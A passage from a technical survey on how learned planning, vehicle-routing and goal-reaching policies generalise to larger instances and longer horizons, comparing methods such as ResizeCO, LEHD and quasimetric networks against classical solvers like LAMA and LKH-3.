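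The policy-gradient network solved all its Blocksworld test instances over nearly the same range of sizes. But it could train on every reachable state of its small instances, while Gupta and colleagues used only the states along nine example plans. Their method is therefore most interesting where training data are scarce.

Müller and colleagues studied networks that estimate the cost of reaching the goal. If a network estimates this cost for a state, the policy has to run it on every possible next state before each move. If it estimates the cost for each action, one run on the current state is enough. In their tests, policies that evaluated states took 4 to 18 times as long on average as policies that evaluated actions, depending on the network design.

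Ordinary imitation of an optimal planner worked badly for learning action costs. The planner's solutions contain only the actions it chose, so the network had no training examples showing that other actions were worse. The network predicted the cost of the planner's actions to within about half a step on average, but its estimates for the other actions differed from its estimates for the planner's actions by only 0.7 steps. The estimates were often identical, and the policy then chose at random.

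Müller and colleagues therefore added a penalty when the estimate for any other action was less than one step above the true cost of the planner's action. This can wrongly penalise an equally good action, but the planner's choice still ranks first. A refined version raises the minimum estimate further when a quick calculation shows that an action is even worse. The table shows the largest size each policy reached before coverage fell below 30%, for networks selected using growing validation sets.

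| Domain | Training sizes (objects) | State costs | Action costs | Action costs with refined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 2–16 | 52 | 5 | 55 |
| Transport | 6–38 | 72 | 46 | 100 |
| Rovers | 10–26 | 53 | 36 | 100 |
| Floortile | 7–18 | None solved | None solved | 62 |

Testing stopped at size 100. Computing time was unlimited, so the gains come from better choices of action rather than from speed.

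### Looking several actions ahead

A policy can also choose among states that are several actions away. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned policy with a short search. Before each decision, the search explores outwards from the current state and discards any state that contains no fact new to the search. The policy picks one of the remaining states, and the agent carries out all the actions that lead there. When a truck delivers n packages one at a time, 2n such jumps are enough on a grid of any size, because each pick-up or delivery takes one jump.

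The number of possible facts limits this search and can grow quickly. With 488 blocks, there are about 238,000 facts of the form on(x, y). Aichmüller and colleagues therefore replaced one of the two blocks with "some block" when checking whether a fact was new. The fact on(A, B) then counts as new if A has not yet been on any block, or if no block has yet been on B. This leaves 976 possibilities. Facts mentioned in the goal keep their full form so that the search can detect them.

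The researchers also changed how the network receives the results of the search. Earlier versions processed every reachable state separately, but the new version puts them all into one graph, where each state has a node linked to the facts that differ from the current state. The network can then score every option in a single pass, and models that had needed more than 24 GB of graphics memory could train with 4 GB.

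Results from Logistics show the effect of each change. Training instances had at most 26 objects, and the 100 test instances had 60 to 120. Lookahead with the old encoding solved at most seven of the test instances, and the new encoding without lookahead solved 70. The new encoding with lookahead solved 97, without the extra fact about cities that the policy-gradient study had added by hand. The new encoding evidently contributed most of the improvement in this domain.

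### Comparison with a classical planner

Aichmüller and colleagues tested their policies and the classical planner LAMA on the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each domain had 90 test instances, and both the policies and LAMA had up to an hour per instance.

| Domain | Most objects in training | Most objects in test | Lookahead policy | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 20 | 488 | 100% | 63% |
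| Miconic | 21 | 681 | 100% | 100% |
| Spanner | 22 | 833 | 100% | 33% |
| Satellite | 32 | 402 | 98% | 100% |
| Transport | 34 | 354 | 96% | 80% |
| Ferry | 25 | 1,461 | 89% | 82% |
| Rovers | 28 | 596 | 74% | 87% |
| Childsnack | 41 | 1,327 | 71% | 40% |
| Sokoban | 128 | 9,884 | 14% | 49% |
| Floortile | 40 | 1,022 | 0% | 17% |

The policies solved 668 of the 900 instances and LAMA solved 586. The policies' total is somewhat inflated because the researchers tested five saved networks per domain and reported the best result. Choosing the best result is unlikely to explain the largest differences. The policy solved all 30 of the hardest Blocksworld instances, for example, and LAMA solved three.

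Sokoban is the clearest case where search remains necessary. Deciding whether a level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, so a compact policy is unlikely to choose actions both quickly and correctly in every level. The policy solved only 13 levels, all in the easiest third, while LAMA solved that entire third and 14 of the medium levels. Two planners that use learned estimates to guide a search solved 32 and 38 levels, so learning can still help as part of a search.

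In Floortile, the problem seems to be the training method. The robots can't step on painted tiles, so a few wrong moves can make the goal unreachable. Aichmüller and colleagues used reinforcement learning and explain that failed attempts rarely taught the policy anything useful. Müller and colleagues instead trained on an optimal planner's solutions. Their policy solved 38% of the competition's Floortile instances within one minute each, compared with 17% for LAMA-first.

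Childsnack has a different limit, the number of legal actions. The hardest instance has 47 million in its starting state, and just listing them takes about ten minutes. A policy that scores every action can't scale much further in such a domain. Aichmüller and colleagues suggest building an action piece by piece, for example by choosing the bread before the filling, but they have not tested this.

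LAMA was also ahead in Rovers and Satellite, although its lead in Satellite was only two instances with lookahead. LAMA-first was ahead in both domains in the one-minute tests of Müller and colleagues. A classical planner can also start on a new domain immediately, whereas Aichmüller and colleagues trained five networks per domain for up to 12 hours each. For a handful of instances, the planner is therefore the better first choice, even in domains where a trained policy would eventually solve more.

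## Taking a route-planning policy from a hundred stops to ten thousand

A planning policy either reaches the goal or fails, but in routing a valid route is easy to find and a short one is hard to find. As the number of stops grows, a policy that copes badly with size therefore produces routes that are increasingly longer than the best one. Researchers have tried several remedies, often testing them on the same kinds of instances.

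The *travelling salesperson problem* is to find the shortest round trip that visits every stop once. In most studies, the stops are random points in a square, with straight-line distances between them. The *capacitated vehicle routing problem*, called vehicle routing below, adds a depot, a demand for each customer and a limit on how much each vehicle can carry. Each vehicle starts and ends at the depot, and exactly one vehicle visits each customer.

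The *optimality gap* measures how much longer a solution is than a reference solution:

gap = 100% × (length − reference length) / reference length

A 105 km route has a gap of 5% if the reference route is 100 km. For the travelling salesperson problem, the reference usually comes from the exact solver Concorde or, on the largest instances, from LKH-3, a classical program that improves a route by swapping some of its edges for others. For vehicle routing, it usually comes from HGS, a genetic algorithm combined with local search.

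### Building a route one stop at a time

*Towards Generalization-Oriented Models for Vehicle Routing Problems with Mixture-of-Experts* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design with two parts. An encoder turns each stop into a vector that also reflects the other stops. A decoder then uses the current stop, the remaining capacity and the stops already visited to assign each stop a probability of being next. The policy picks a stop and repeats this until the route is complete.

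A mask sets the probability to zero for visited stops and for customers whose demand no longer fits in the vehicle, so the policy always produces a valid route.

### Early tests with 200 stops

In *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Joshi, Cappart and colleagues (2020) trained policies on 20 to 50 stops and tested them on up to 200. Their baseline was furthest insertion, a method that needs no training and repeatedly inserts the stop farthest from the partial route into that route. In their main comparison at 200 stops, furthest insertion beat every learned policy.

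After 500 hours of training on 12.8 million instances with 200 stops, a policy still did worse at that size than one trained on 20 to 50 stops. A policy trained at the test size is therefore a useful comparison only if its training has succeeded. Training the small-instance policy further on 200-stop instances did improve it, and some of the best later results use the same idea.

Joshi and colleagues also found that policies trained on maps of 20 to 50 stops did no better on larger maps than policies trained only on maps of 50. Networks that summed the vectors of neighbouring stops did worse on large maps than networks that ignored neighbours, much like the graph-search networks that failed when they used sums. Linking each stop to its nearest 20% of stops helped, but linking it to a fixed number of stops did not. With a fixed percentage, information can cross a map of any size in the same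 number of rounds.

In *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 344 learned methods and tested representative ones on instances unlike their training data. Many of those tested did worse than random insertion or the nearest-neighbour rule of always driving to the closest unvisited stop.

### Choosing only among nearby stops

A good route rarely makes long jumps, so a policy can limit its choice to the stops closest to its current position. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems* with LEHD, a policy trained on 100 stops. They gave it only the 100 nearest unvisited stops at each step, with and without rescaling those stops to resemble a training map.

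| Stops | Gap, all stops | Gap, 100 nearest | Gap, 100 nearest, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.11% | 4.45% | 2.96% |
| 5,000 | 15.46% | 12.80% | 3.32% |
| 10,000 | 27.24% | 17.42% | 3.77% |
| 50,000 | Out of memory | 48.00% | 3.42% |
| 100,000 | Out of memory | 121.42% | 3.24% |

Limiting the number of stops isn't enough, because their spacing also changes. On a map with 100,000 evenly scattered stops, the 100 nearest lie in a patch less than 4% as wide as the map, whereas in training 100 stops filled the whole square. Rescaling the patch to the size of the training square removes most of this difference, and the gap then hardly changes between 1,000 and 100,000 stops.

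A gap can stay stable as maps grow and still be large. LEHD's gap is about 0.5% on 100 stops, its training size, and the rescaled version's gap on large maps is several times that. Chen and colleagues also applied their method to POMO, a policy that generalises less well. Its routes were still about 30% longer than LKH-3's typical routes at both 1,000 and 100,000 stops.

Using a language model to search for better ways of rescaling lowered LEHD's gap by at most about 0.3 percentage points compared with an existing hand-written rule. Repeatedly rebuilding random parts of the finished route helped more. Combined with averaging over several rotated or mirrored views of the stops, 1,000 rounds of rebuilding reduced the gap to 0.28% at 1,000 stops and 1.63% at 100,000.

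A policy that takes only nearby stops as input can't plan for the rest of the map. In *GELD*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore combine a local decoder with an encoder that covers the whole map. The encoder divides the map into regions and passes information through regional averages, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of stops, not the square of that number. They trained the policy on problems of several sizes and used it with conventional heuristics on an instance with 744,710 stops.

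### Re-encoding the stops that remain

At each step, a policy only needs to find the shortest path from its current position through the unvisited stops and back to the start. LEHD and a similar policy, BQ-NCO, therefore process the remaining problem afresh at every step. After 900 stops of a 1,000-stop route, the remaining problem has 100 stops, the size they were trained on.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, two policies that re-encode the stops had gaps of 3.1% and 2.3% at 1,000 stops after training on 100. POMO, which encodes the stops only once, had a gap of 40.6%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of re-encoding, because POMO learned by reinforcement learning and the other two by imitation.

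Re-encoding helps less as the number of stops grows. On a 10,000-stop route, 99% of decisions still involve more than 100 remaining stops, and both policies had gaps of at least 25%. Re-encoding also takes a lot of computation. With ordinary attention, the computation for each step grows with the square of the number of remaining stops, so the total for a route grows with the cube of its length. In later tests by Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (*Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*, 2026), LEHD took about 0.8 seconds per instance at 1,000 stops and over ten minutes at 10,000.

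### Splitting a large map

Another way to keep the policy near its training size is to divide the instance into small problems, solve them separately and join the results. GLOP, which does this, had gaps of 2.85% at 1,000 stops and 5.14% at 100,000 in Chen and colleagues' tests. It solved all 16 of Davidovitch and colleagues' 10,000-stop test instances in 29 seconds, with a gap of 5.27%.

Splitting the problem ignores how its parts affect one another. The best way through one neighbourhood depends on where the route enters and leaves it, which depends on the neighbourhoods around it. Xiao and colleagues point out that even optimal solutions to the parts can therefore combine into a poor overall solution. Vehicle routing is harder to split because it also requires dividing the customers among vehicles. GLOP's gap on vehicle routing was about 11% at 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 customers.

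### Learning to improve a finished route

A policy can also start from a complete route and improve it step by step. The standard change, called *2-opt*, removes two edges and reconnects the route the other way round. If the route goes from a to b and later from c to d, the new route goes from a to c and from b to d, and reverses everything in between. The saving depends on only four distances:

saving = d(a, b) + d(c, d) − d(a, c) − d(b, d)

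This formula holds on a map of any size, but earlier learned policies failed badly on larger maps. NeuOpt had a gap of 0.36% at its training size of 100 stops and 1,229% at 1,000. *A First Guess Is Rarely the Final Answer* (Irazusta Garmendia, 2026) examines three possible causes.

- **Position codes.** These policies find the next stop on the route through a code for each stop's position. In one common scheme, the codes go once around a circle, so the next position is a turn of 3.6 degrees with 100 stops and 0.36 degrees with 1,000. With 1,000 stops, a network that has learned to turn by 3.6 degrees therefore moves ten stops along the route instead of one.
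- **Lengths.** On a map of fixed area, the edges of a good route are about three times shorter with 1,000 stops than with 100, so the network receives unfamiliar values.
- **Number of moves.** A route has 4,850 possible 2-opt moves with 100 stops and 498,500 with 1,000. The network has to pick out a few good moves from far more candidates, and the savings it compares are smaller.

NICO, the policy proposed in the same paper, describes a route by its edges instead of its stops, using relative lengths and turning angles that don't depend on the scale of the map. It also calculates each move's exact saving and adds it to the network's score for that move. The table shows the gap at 1,000 stops for policies trained on at most 100.

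| How the network sees the route | Without exact savings | With exact savings |
|---|---|---|
| Stops with position codes | 747% | 4.96% |
| Edges with coordinates and lengths | 22.8% | 3.10% |
| Edges with relative measures only | 1,624% | 1.13% |

The relative measures are the best choice when the program supplies the exact savings, but the worst when it doesn't. They leave out distances that the network would need to compute the savings itself. Once the program supplies the savings, the network no longer needs those distances and benefits from inputs that stay similar as the map grows. A version with exact savings but no network had a gap of 5.14%, so the network still learns something useful.

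NICO's gap rose only from 1.13% at 1,000 stops to 1.40% at 2,000. However, it needs a lot of computing time because it makes ten moves per stop and scores every possible move each time. At 2,000 stops, it took about as long on a graphics processor as LKH-3 took on a 12-core processor, and LKH-3 produced better routes, which served as the reference for the gap. NICO can also improve other policies' routes. At 1,000 stops, it reduced BQ-NCO's gap from 2.19% to 0.82%.

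### Further training at the target size without solutions

The remedies so far keep a policy trained on small maps and change how it handles large ones. ResizeCO (Davidovitch and colleagues, October 2026) instead continues training the policy on large maps. The main obstacle is the computation needed to find correct solutions. For vehicle routing with 10,000 customers, the researchers ran HGS for four hours on each test instance to get a reference solution. Doing the same for their 20,000 training instances would take 80,000 hours. ResizeCO avoids this by learning from route lengths alone in the second of its three stages.

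ResizeCO is a diffusion solver trained with supervision on small maps. In training, the network receives a near-optimal route with some edges hidden and learns to predict the missing ones. It outputs a table with a score for how likely the route is to directly connect each pair of stops.

**Reinforcement learning on large maps.** For each unsolved map, the program builds a group of 8 to 64 routes by repeatedly drawing the next stop according to the network's scores. It briefly improves each route with 2-opt and measures its length. A route's reward R is its length with a minus sign, and its advantage A compares this reward with the rest of the group:

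A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the policy more likely to repeat choices from shorter-than-average routes and less likely to repeat choices from longer ones. With too little 2-opt, random errors in building the routes dominate the comparison, and with too much, the routes end up too alike to compare usefully.

How routes are built also matters. Most diffusion solvers rank all edges on the map by score and add them in that order. When Davidovitch and colleagues built their training routes that way, reinforcement learning did not improve the network. They suggest this is because the ranking compares unrelated edges, whereas sampling the next stop compares only edges leaving the current stop.

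At run time, the trained network produces its table of scores once, and the program builds one or more routes from it. The program then searches for better routes by exchanging up to five edges at a time, testing many exchanges in parallel on a graphics processor.

### Attention to nearby stops at 100 and 1,000 stops

ResizeCO also changes the network, because attention in an ordinary transformer can spread too thinly as the number of stops grows. Its encoder first collects information from each stop's near neighbours, then uses it to direct attention.

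Davidovitch and colleagues trained both kinds of network on maps with 100 stops and found that, on maps of that size, both gave more attention to near stops than to distant ones. On maps with 1,000 stops, only the modified network did.

Results from other diffusion solvers also suggest that a local view helps. DIFUSCO passes messages only between near neighbours, while MaskCO uses a transformer. When both were trained on 100 stops and tested on 10,000, DIFUSCO's gap was 6.75% and MaskCO's was 362%. The solvers differ in other ways too, so the encoder may not explain the whole difference.

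### Results at 500, 1,000 and 10,000 stops

The table shows gaps for three increases in size. The times are totals for the 16 instances with 10,000 stops. Only ResizeCO was trained further at the target size, and LKH-3 needs no training.

| Solver | From 100 to 500 | From 500 to 1,000 | From 1,000 to 10,000 | Time at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSCO | 3.88% | 0.245% | 24.97% | 3.4 minutes |
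| MaskCO | 3.99% | 0.662% | 5.26% | 3.4 minutes |
| DIFUSCO | 3.27% | 2.27% | 3.18% | 29.6 minutes |
| ResizeCO | 0.329% | 0.208% | 2.05% | 34 seconds |
| LKH-3, fastest setting | 0.118% | 0.139% | 0.085% | 5.6 minutes |

GenSCO, another diffusion solver, shows why solvers need to be tested on more than one increase in size. It was almost as good as ResizeCO from 500 to 1,000 stops, but its gap was about 100 times larger from 1,000 to 10,000.

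Davidovitch and colleagues also removed parts of ResizeCO one at a time.

| Version | From 100 to 500 | From 500 to 1,000 | From 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.329% | 0.208% | 0.813% |
| No training at the target size | 2.71% | 0.774% | 3.23% |
| No training on small maps first | 2.29% | 2.75% | 2.67% |
| Ordinary transformer encoder | 0.521% | 0.269% | 2.42% |
| No multi-edge search | 0.456% | 0.282% | 1.29% |

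The zero-shot version of ResizeCO, which has no training at the target size, has a gap about eight times that of the full method when going from 100 to 500 stops. The full method's low gaps therefore come largely from training at the larger size. Small maps still matter as a starting point, which agrees with the earlier finding that training from scratch on large maps is inefficient. The modified encoder makes little difference when the number of stops doubles but a large difference when it grows tenfold.

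One network can be used for several sizes. Starting from the 100-stop network, the researchers trained a single network on a mix of larger sizes. Its gaps were 0.36% at 500 stops, 0.97% at 1,000 and 4.27% at 10,000, compared with 0.33%, 0.81% and 4.03% for separate networks.

Some methods train by imitating their own improved routes instead of using reinforcement learning, much like the networks that labelled their own larger cases. Routing suits this approach because a program can easily check whether a route is valid and shorter than the last one. One such solver, SIT, had a gap of 3.04% at 10,000 stops. A self-trained version of MaskCO stopped improving within four rounds.

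### How much better LKH-3 still is

On the travelling salesperson problem with 10,000 stops, LKH-3's gap was about 24 times smaller than ResizeCO's. ResizeCO was about ten times faster, but it ran on a graphics processor and LKH-3 on a single processor core. The 16 test instances are independent, so LKH-3 could solve them on 16 cores in roughly 20 seconds if each core ran at the same speed. ResizeCO's time also excludes its training.

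More time does not close the difference for ResizeCO, which still had a gap of 1.83% after 8.8 minutes with 32 routes per instance. The rescaled version of LEHD reached 1.13% on similar instances after 1,000 rounds of rebuilding, but took about five minutes per instance. LKH-3 is therefore the better choice at this size unless an answer is needed within a few seconds.

At 1,000 stops, the methods were closer. With eight routes per instance, ResizeCO solved the test set in 17 seconds with a gap of 0.112%, compared with 23 seconds and 0.139% for the fastest LKH-3 setting. With about a minute, LKH-3 was ahead again, with gaps of 0.036% to 0.096%.

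The published comparisons are less informative for much larger maps. At 100,000 stops, Chen and colleagues report 29 seconds for their basic method, with a gap of 3.22%, and 25 hours for LKH-3. They don't report a faster LKH-3 setting, although Davidovitch and colleagues found one that lost very little quality at 10,000 stops.

### Negative gaps in vehicle routing

ResizeCO was trained on vehicle-routing problems with 1,000 customers and then on problems with 10,000. At the larger size it had a gap of −0.096%, which means its routes were slightly shorter than the reference routes. The optimum for these instances is unknown, so ResizeCO's routes could still be longer than necessary. If the reference routes are 1% longer than the optimum, for example, ResizeCO's are about 0.9% longer.

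This also complicates comparisons between sizes. ResizeCO's gap fell from 3.18% at 500 customers to 2.76% at 1,000, but this may be because the reference is farther from the optimum on larger instances. The gap for short runs of HGS also fell, from 2.96% to 2.44% to 0.85% across the three sizes, although these runs had more time per instance at the larger sizes. When the reference isn't optimal, a developer should compare route lengths at the same size before drawing conclusions from the trend.

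ResizeCO still outperforms the short HGS runs at 10,000 customers. It solved 128 instances in 50 minutes, while HGS took 2.2 hours on one core and produced routes about 1% longer. Using more cores would make HGS faster but would not shorten its routes.

### Why some vehicle-routing policies transfer almost unchanged

Some 2026 results show hardly any loss between sizes. Davidovitch and colleagues tested BQ-NCO and LEHD, both trained on 100 customers, and found gaps of 3.67% and 3.63% at 500 customers and 3.53% and 3.66% at 1,000. However, BQ-NCO's gap rose to 9.12% at 10,000. Rafiey, Xu and Karalias also report strong generalisation between sizes on the travelling salesperson problem in *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank–Wolfe* (2026). Their network produces only a tree connecting the stops, which a classical algorithm turns into a route. The method's gaps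 are larger, at 7.30% for 500 stops and 8.27% for 1,000.

In the vehicle-routing tests, each vehicle served about ten customers whether the instance had 500 or 10,000, because demands averaged 5 and every vehicle could carry 50. Larger instances needed more vehicles, but each route stayed about the same length.

Results are worse when the routes also get longer. NICO's tests used larger vehicles for larger instances. Its gap was 4.37% with 500 customers and 8.98% with 1,000, where each vehicle served about 50 customers. ResizeCO's gap was 8.64% on a group of real-world instances with 7,000 to 15,000 customers and 21 to 100 customers per vehicle. It was below 4% on smaller real-world instances with 7 to 14 customers per vehicle. These instances also differ in geography and total size, so longer routes may not be the only cause.

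*Improving Cross-Problem Vehicle Routing with Locally Augmented Preferences and Representation Disentanglement* (2026) tests a solver trained on 100 customers on a standard collection of 100 vehicle-routing instances. The solver had a gap of 3.7% on instances with up to 250 customers, 5.7% on medium-sized ones and 8.2% on the largest. The instances also vary in layout and demand, so the rise isn't purely an effect of size. A developer can separate the causes by generating instances that vary vehicle capacity while keeping the number of customers fixed, then adding customers while keeping capacity fixed.

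## Reaching goals farther away than any seen in training

A larger delivery map adds new stops. In horizon generalisation, the world stays the same and only the distance between start and goal grows.

A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the current state and a goal as inputs, so one network can be used for any goal. Developers often train such policies on recorded runs. They pick a state from a run, treat a later state in the same run as the goal, and use the action recorded at the first state as an example of how to get there. How far ahead they choose the goal determines the training distance.

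### Distances that depend on direction

Many of these policies learn how far each state is from the goal and choose the action that reduces this distance most. Let d(s, g) be the fewest steps from state s to goal g. It is zero if s and g are the same and positive otherwise. For any third state w, it also obeys the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

This holds because going through w is one way of getting to g. A function with these properties is a *quasimetric*. An ordinary metric must also give the same distance in both directions, but travel often takes more steps one way than the other. For example, a robot may drop off a ledge in one step and need 30 steps to walk back up.

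If a waypoint w lies on a shortest path to a goal g, the distance to g equals the distance to w plus the distance from w to g, so the best action towards w is also a best action towards g. A policy has *planning invariance* if it takes the same action when given the goal as when given a waypoint on the way there. Such a policy gains nothing from a program that supplies waypoints. The shortest-path networks of Tong and colleagues were far from planning invariant, because they often failed on a whole path even when they could solve both of its parts.

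### The doubling proof

Myers and colleagues prove that if a policy always reduces a quasimetric distance and acts optimally for every pair of states less than some distance apart, it acts optimally for every pair. For example, if such a policy is optimal for all goals up to 10 steps away, it is also optimal for a goal 20 steps away.

1. Some waypoint w lies on a shortest path, 10 steps from the start and 10 from the goal.
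2. Given w as its goal, the policy would act optimally, because w is only 10 steps away.
3. That action is also optimal for the real goal. It leaves 9 steps to w, and therefore 19 to the goal.
4. By planning invariance, the policy takes the same action when given the real goal.
5. The same reasoning applies from the next state, so the policy arrives after 20 steps.

The policy is therefore optimal up to 20 steps. Repeating the argument extends this to 40 steps, then 80, until it covers the whole world.

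A policy without planning invariance may not generalise to farther goals. Myers and colleagues describe a policy that acts optimally for all goals up to H steps away but takes a bad action towards one goal that is H + 1 steps away, so tests on nearer goals would never reveal the mistake.

### What the proof assumes

To reach distant goals, the policy must succeed on short trips everywhere. If a single door connects two halves of a building and the policy can't get through it, every long trip between the halves fails, even if 99% of short trips succeed. Planning invariance can't make up for failures on short trips. A policy that moves at random is planning invariant, because it ignores both goals and waypoints, but it often misses even nearby goals.

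The proof also rules out new states, so it does not cover a move to a larger building.

The distance must also be accurate. The theorem uses the true distance, which is defined by the best possible policy, and a policy that always reduces that distance is optimal anyway. A trained network only estimates it. Designers can build networks whose estimates obey the triangle inequality whatever the weights, but *NFTR* (2026), a paper on choosing waypoints, points out that the inequality can hold even if the distances are inaccurate. For example, capping the true distances at 10 still gives a quasimetric, and it is correct for all pairs up to 10 steps apart. But it assigns the same distance to every farther goal, so it can't guide the policy until the goal is within 10 steps.

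The triangle inequality only sets an upper limit on the distance between two states. If each step of a 50-step route has length 1, the ends of the route are at most 50 apart, but the network could still put them 10 apart. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, explain that an earlier method called QRL addresses this by limiting the length of every recorded step to 1 and making the distances between states as large as this limit allows. If the data cover enough of the world, each distance ends up equal to the length of the shortest path.

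Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much planning invariance survives when the distances are slightly wrong. Let δ be the largest error in the learned distance, and ε the extra cost of travelling through the waypoint. For a simplified class of continuous systems, the direction towards the waypoint and the direction towards the goal differ by at most

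(8√(2Lδ) + 2√(2Lε)) / m

Here L limits how sharply the learned distance can bend, and m is the smallest slope of the true distance. Because of the square root, the distance error has to fall by a factor of four to halve its part of the bound. The error δ covers all pairs of states, including the distant ones that short training trips leave out, so the bound doesn't guarantee planning invariance for a network that is accurate only for nearby pairs. The required smoothness also fails wherever two routes around an obstacle are equally long.

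### When each doubling loses some success

Myers and colleagues don't expect a real policy to meet these conditions perfectly, so they define η (eta) as the fraction of its success rate that a policy keeps each time the distance doubles. If the policy always succeeds at some starting distance, its success rate after k doublings is η^k.

| η | Success at 2 times the distance | At 8 times | At 64 times | Reach |
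|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% | Almost 0% | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | Unbounded |
| 0.8 | 80% | 51% | 26% | Unbounded |
| 0.95 | 95% | 86% | 74% | Unbounded |

With a constant η, success falls more slowly than under the constant-error model, where each doubling of distance squares the success rate. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time at twice the distance, both models predict 64% at four times the distance. At eight times, the constant-η model predicts 51% and the constant-error model predicts 41%. A test therefore has to cover several doublings to distinguish the two models.

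The last column shows what Myers and colleagues call *reach*, the sum of the success rates over all distances, measured in units of the starting distance. For a cautious estimate, they assume that success falls to its new level at the start of each doubling:

reach = 1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + …

Each doubling covers a range of distances twice as wide as the one before, at η times the success rate, so each term after the first two is 2η times the previous one. If η is below 0.5, the terms shrink and the sum is 1 + η/(1 − 2η). If η is 0.5 or more, the sum grows without limit.

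A policy can have unbounded reach and still rarely get to distant goals. With η = 0.5, each doubling of the distance adds 0.5 to the reach, so ten doublings bring it to 6. The goal is then 1,024 times as far away, and the policy gets there about once in a thousand attempts. The reach keeps growing only because each doubling covers twice as many distances as the one before. If a developer needs 90% success, η = 0.8 is enough for only about 1.4 times the starting distance, and eight times the distance requires an η of about 0.97.

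### Experiments with a maze, an ant and a humanoid

Myers and colleagues first tested the theory in a small maze. They recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps, which connected only 14% of the possible pairs of start and goal. They used these walks to estimate a table of distances. One policy used the table unchanged. For another, they replaced each distance with the smallest total distance through any waypoint and repeated this until the table stopped changing.

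The policy with the corrected table generalised almost perfectly to distant goals, and giving it waypoints didn't improve it further. This confirms the theory in a case where the distances can be corrected directly. But the correction is close to Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. It needs a table of all pairs of states, and most robots have far too many states for that.

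The researchers then replaced the table with neural networks. Networks that measured straight-line distance between learned vectors had an η of about 0.5, and a quasimetric network had about 0.8. Across the designs, a higher η went with a smaller benefit from waypoints, as the theory predicts. The exception was the random policy, which generalised poorly even though waypoints made no difference to it.

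A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot, called the ant, that had trained on goals at most 10 metres away. Both the learning algorithm and the type of distance network affected how well the ant reached farther goals, and no method generalised perfectly. In two further tests, one with an ant in a winding corridor and one with a simulated humanoid, the quasimetric network again had a higher η than a standard one.

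Those two tests compared success at 5 and 10 metres, at 15 and 30, and at 25 and 50. Since training included goals up to 10 metres away, only the last two comparisons measure generalisation to greater distances. Because η is a ratio, it can also be high when the success rate is low. For example, a policy that succeeds 2% of the time at both 25 and 50 metres has an η of 1.

### Crossing large mazes after short recordings

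In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained ant policies on recordings that each covered only 4 metres and tested them in mazes of increasing size. In the largest maze, which can take 4,000 steps to cross, their method was the only one of four that ever succeeded.

Zheng and colleagues combine a quasimetric network with a different way of learning distances. A common approach compares each state with the next one in the recording, so information about a distant goal has to spread through many small updates. Zheng and colleagues also compare each state with states many steps later. If one state comes 30 steps before another, its distance to the goal should be about 30 steps greater. On a large humanoid maze with short recordings, training on this mixture of step lengths gave a 26.5% success rate. The same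 network trained only on single steps never succeeded, so the quasimetric design alone was not enough.

They also ran tests on a real robot arm. Each training recording showed a single task, such as putting an object on a plate, while the longest test required four such tasks in a row. On the two hardest tests, only their policy and one of the three others ever got all the way through.

Yamada and colleagues later compared nine methods on mazes of three sizes. The table shows the success rates of five of the methods for ants that learned from short recordings. Each maze has its own recordings, so no policy is tested in a maze it wasn't trained on.

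| Method | Design | Medium | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRL | Quasimetric, no waypoints | 68% | 13% | 0% |
| HIQL | Waypoints, no quasimetric | 74% | 15% | 0% |
| EikHiQRL | Quasimetric and waypoints | 94% | 81% | 41% |
| ReQRL | Quasimetric and waypoints | 96% | 89% | 67% |
| GAS | Graph of recorded states, no quasimetric | 97% | 92% | 72% |

ReQRL, the method of Yamada and colleagues, also estimates from the recordings how the robot can move over several steps and where the walls are. QRL and HIQL both failed completely in the giant maze, while the methods that combined a quasimetric with waypoints did much better. GAS did slightly better than those without a quasimetric, so the combination is useful but not necessary. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) says that the method of Zheng and colleagues needs stronger assumptions about the structure of distances than ordinary one-step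 learning does, and can perform worse if those assumptions are wrong.

### How distant training goals can weaken a policy nearby

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) found in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that including distant goals in training, an obvious response to failures on long trips, can make a policy worse at reaching nearby goals.

A test on distant goals normally can't isolate the effect of training distance, because the task itself is harder. The researchers therefore used a planner that always gave the policy the best next waypoint, at a fixed distance. The task and waypoint distance stayed the same, and only the training distances varied. On simulated robot-arm tasks, policies trained by imitation performed much worse as their training goals got farther away. Reinforcement learning reduced this decline by an amount that depended on the algorithm.

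Zhou and colleagues attribute the effect to how much the goal reveals about the next action. Suppose recordings show a robot putting three cubes in their places, in random order. If the training goal is the state after one cube, it shows which cube the robot moved first, which is 1.58 bits of information. If the goal is the state after two cubes, either of them could have been first, so the goal gives only 0.58 bits. The state after all three cubes gives no information about which came first, so an imitation policy trained only on such final states can ignore the goal when choosing the first cube and still fit the recordings equally well.

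A goal farther ahead in a recording is provably never more informative about the current action than a nearer one, provided that the recorded actions depended only on the current state. The information shrinks when different routes lead to the same later state. It need not shrink if, for example, the recorded robot always walked straight to the end of a corridor.

Reinforcement learning has another source of information, its estimates of each action's value, but this too weakens with distance to the goal. If the value of a goal d steps away is 0.99^d, the difference in value between a step towards the goal and a step away from it is about 140 times smaller at 500 steps than at 10. Small errors in the estimates can then hide which action is better.

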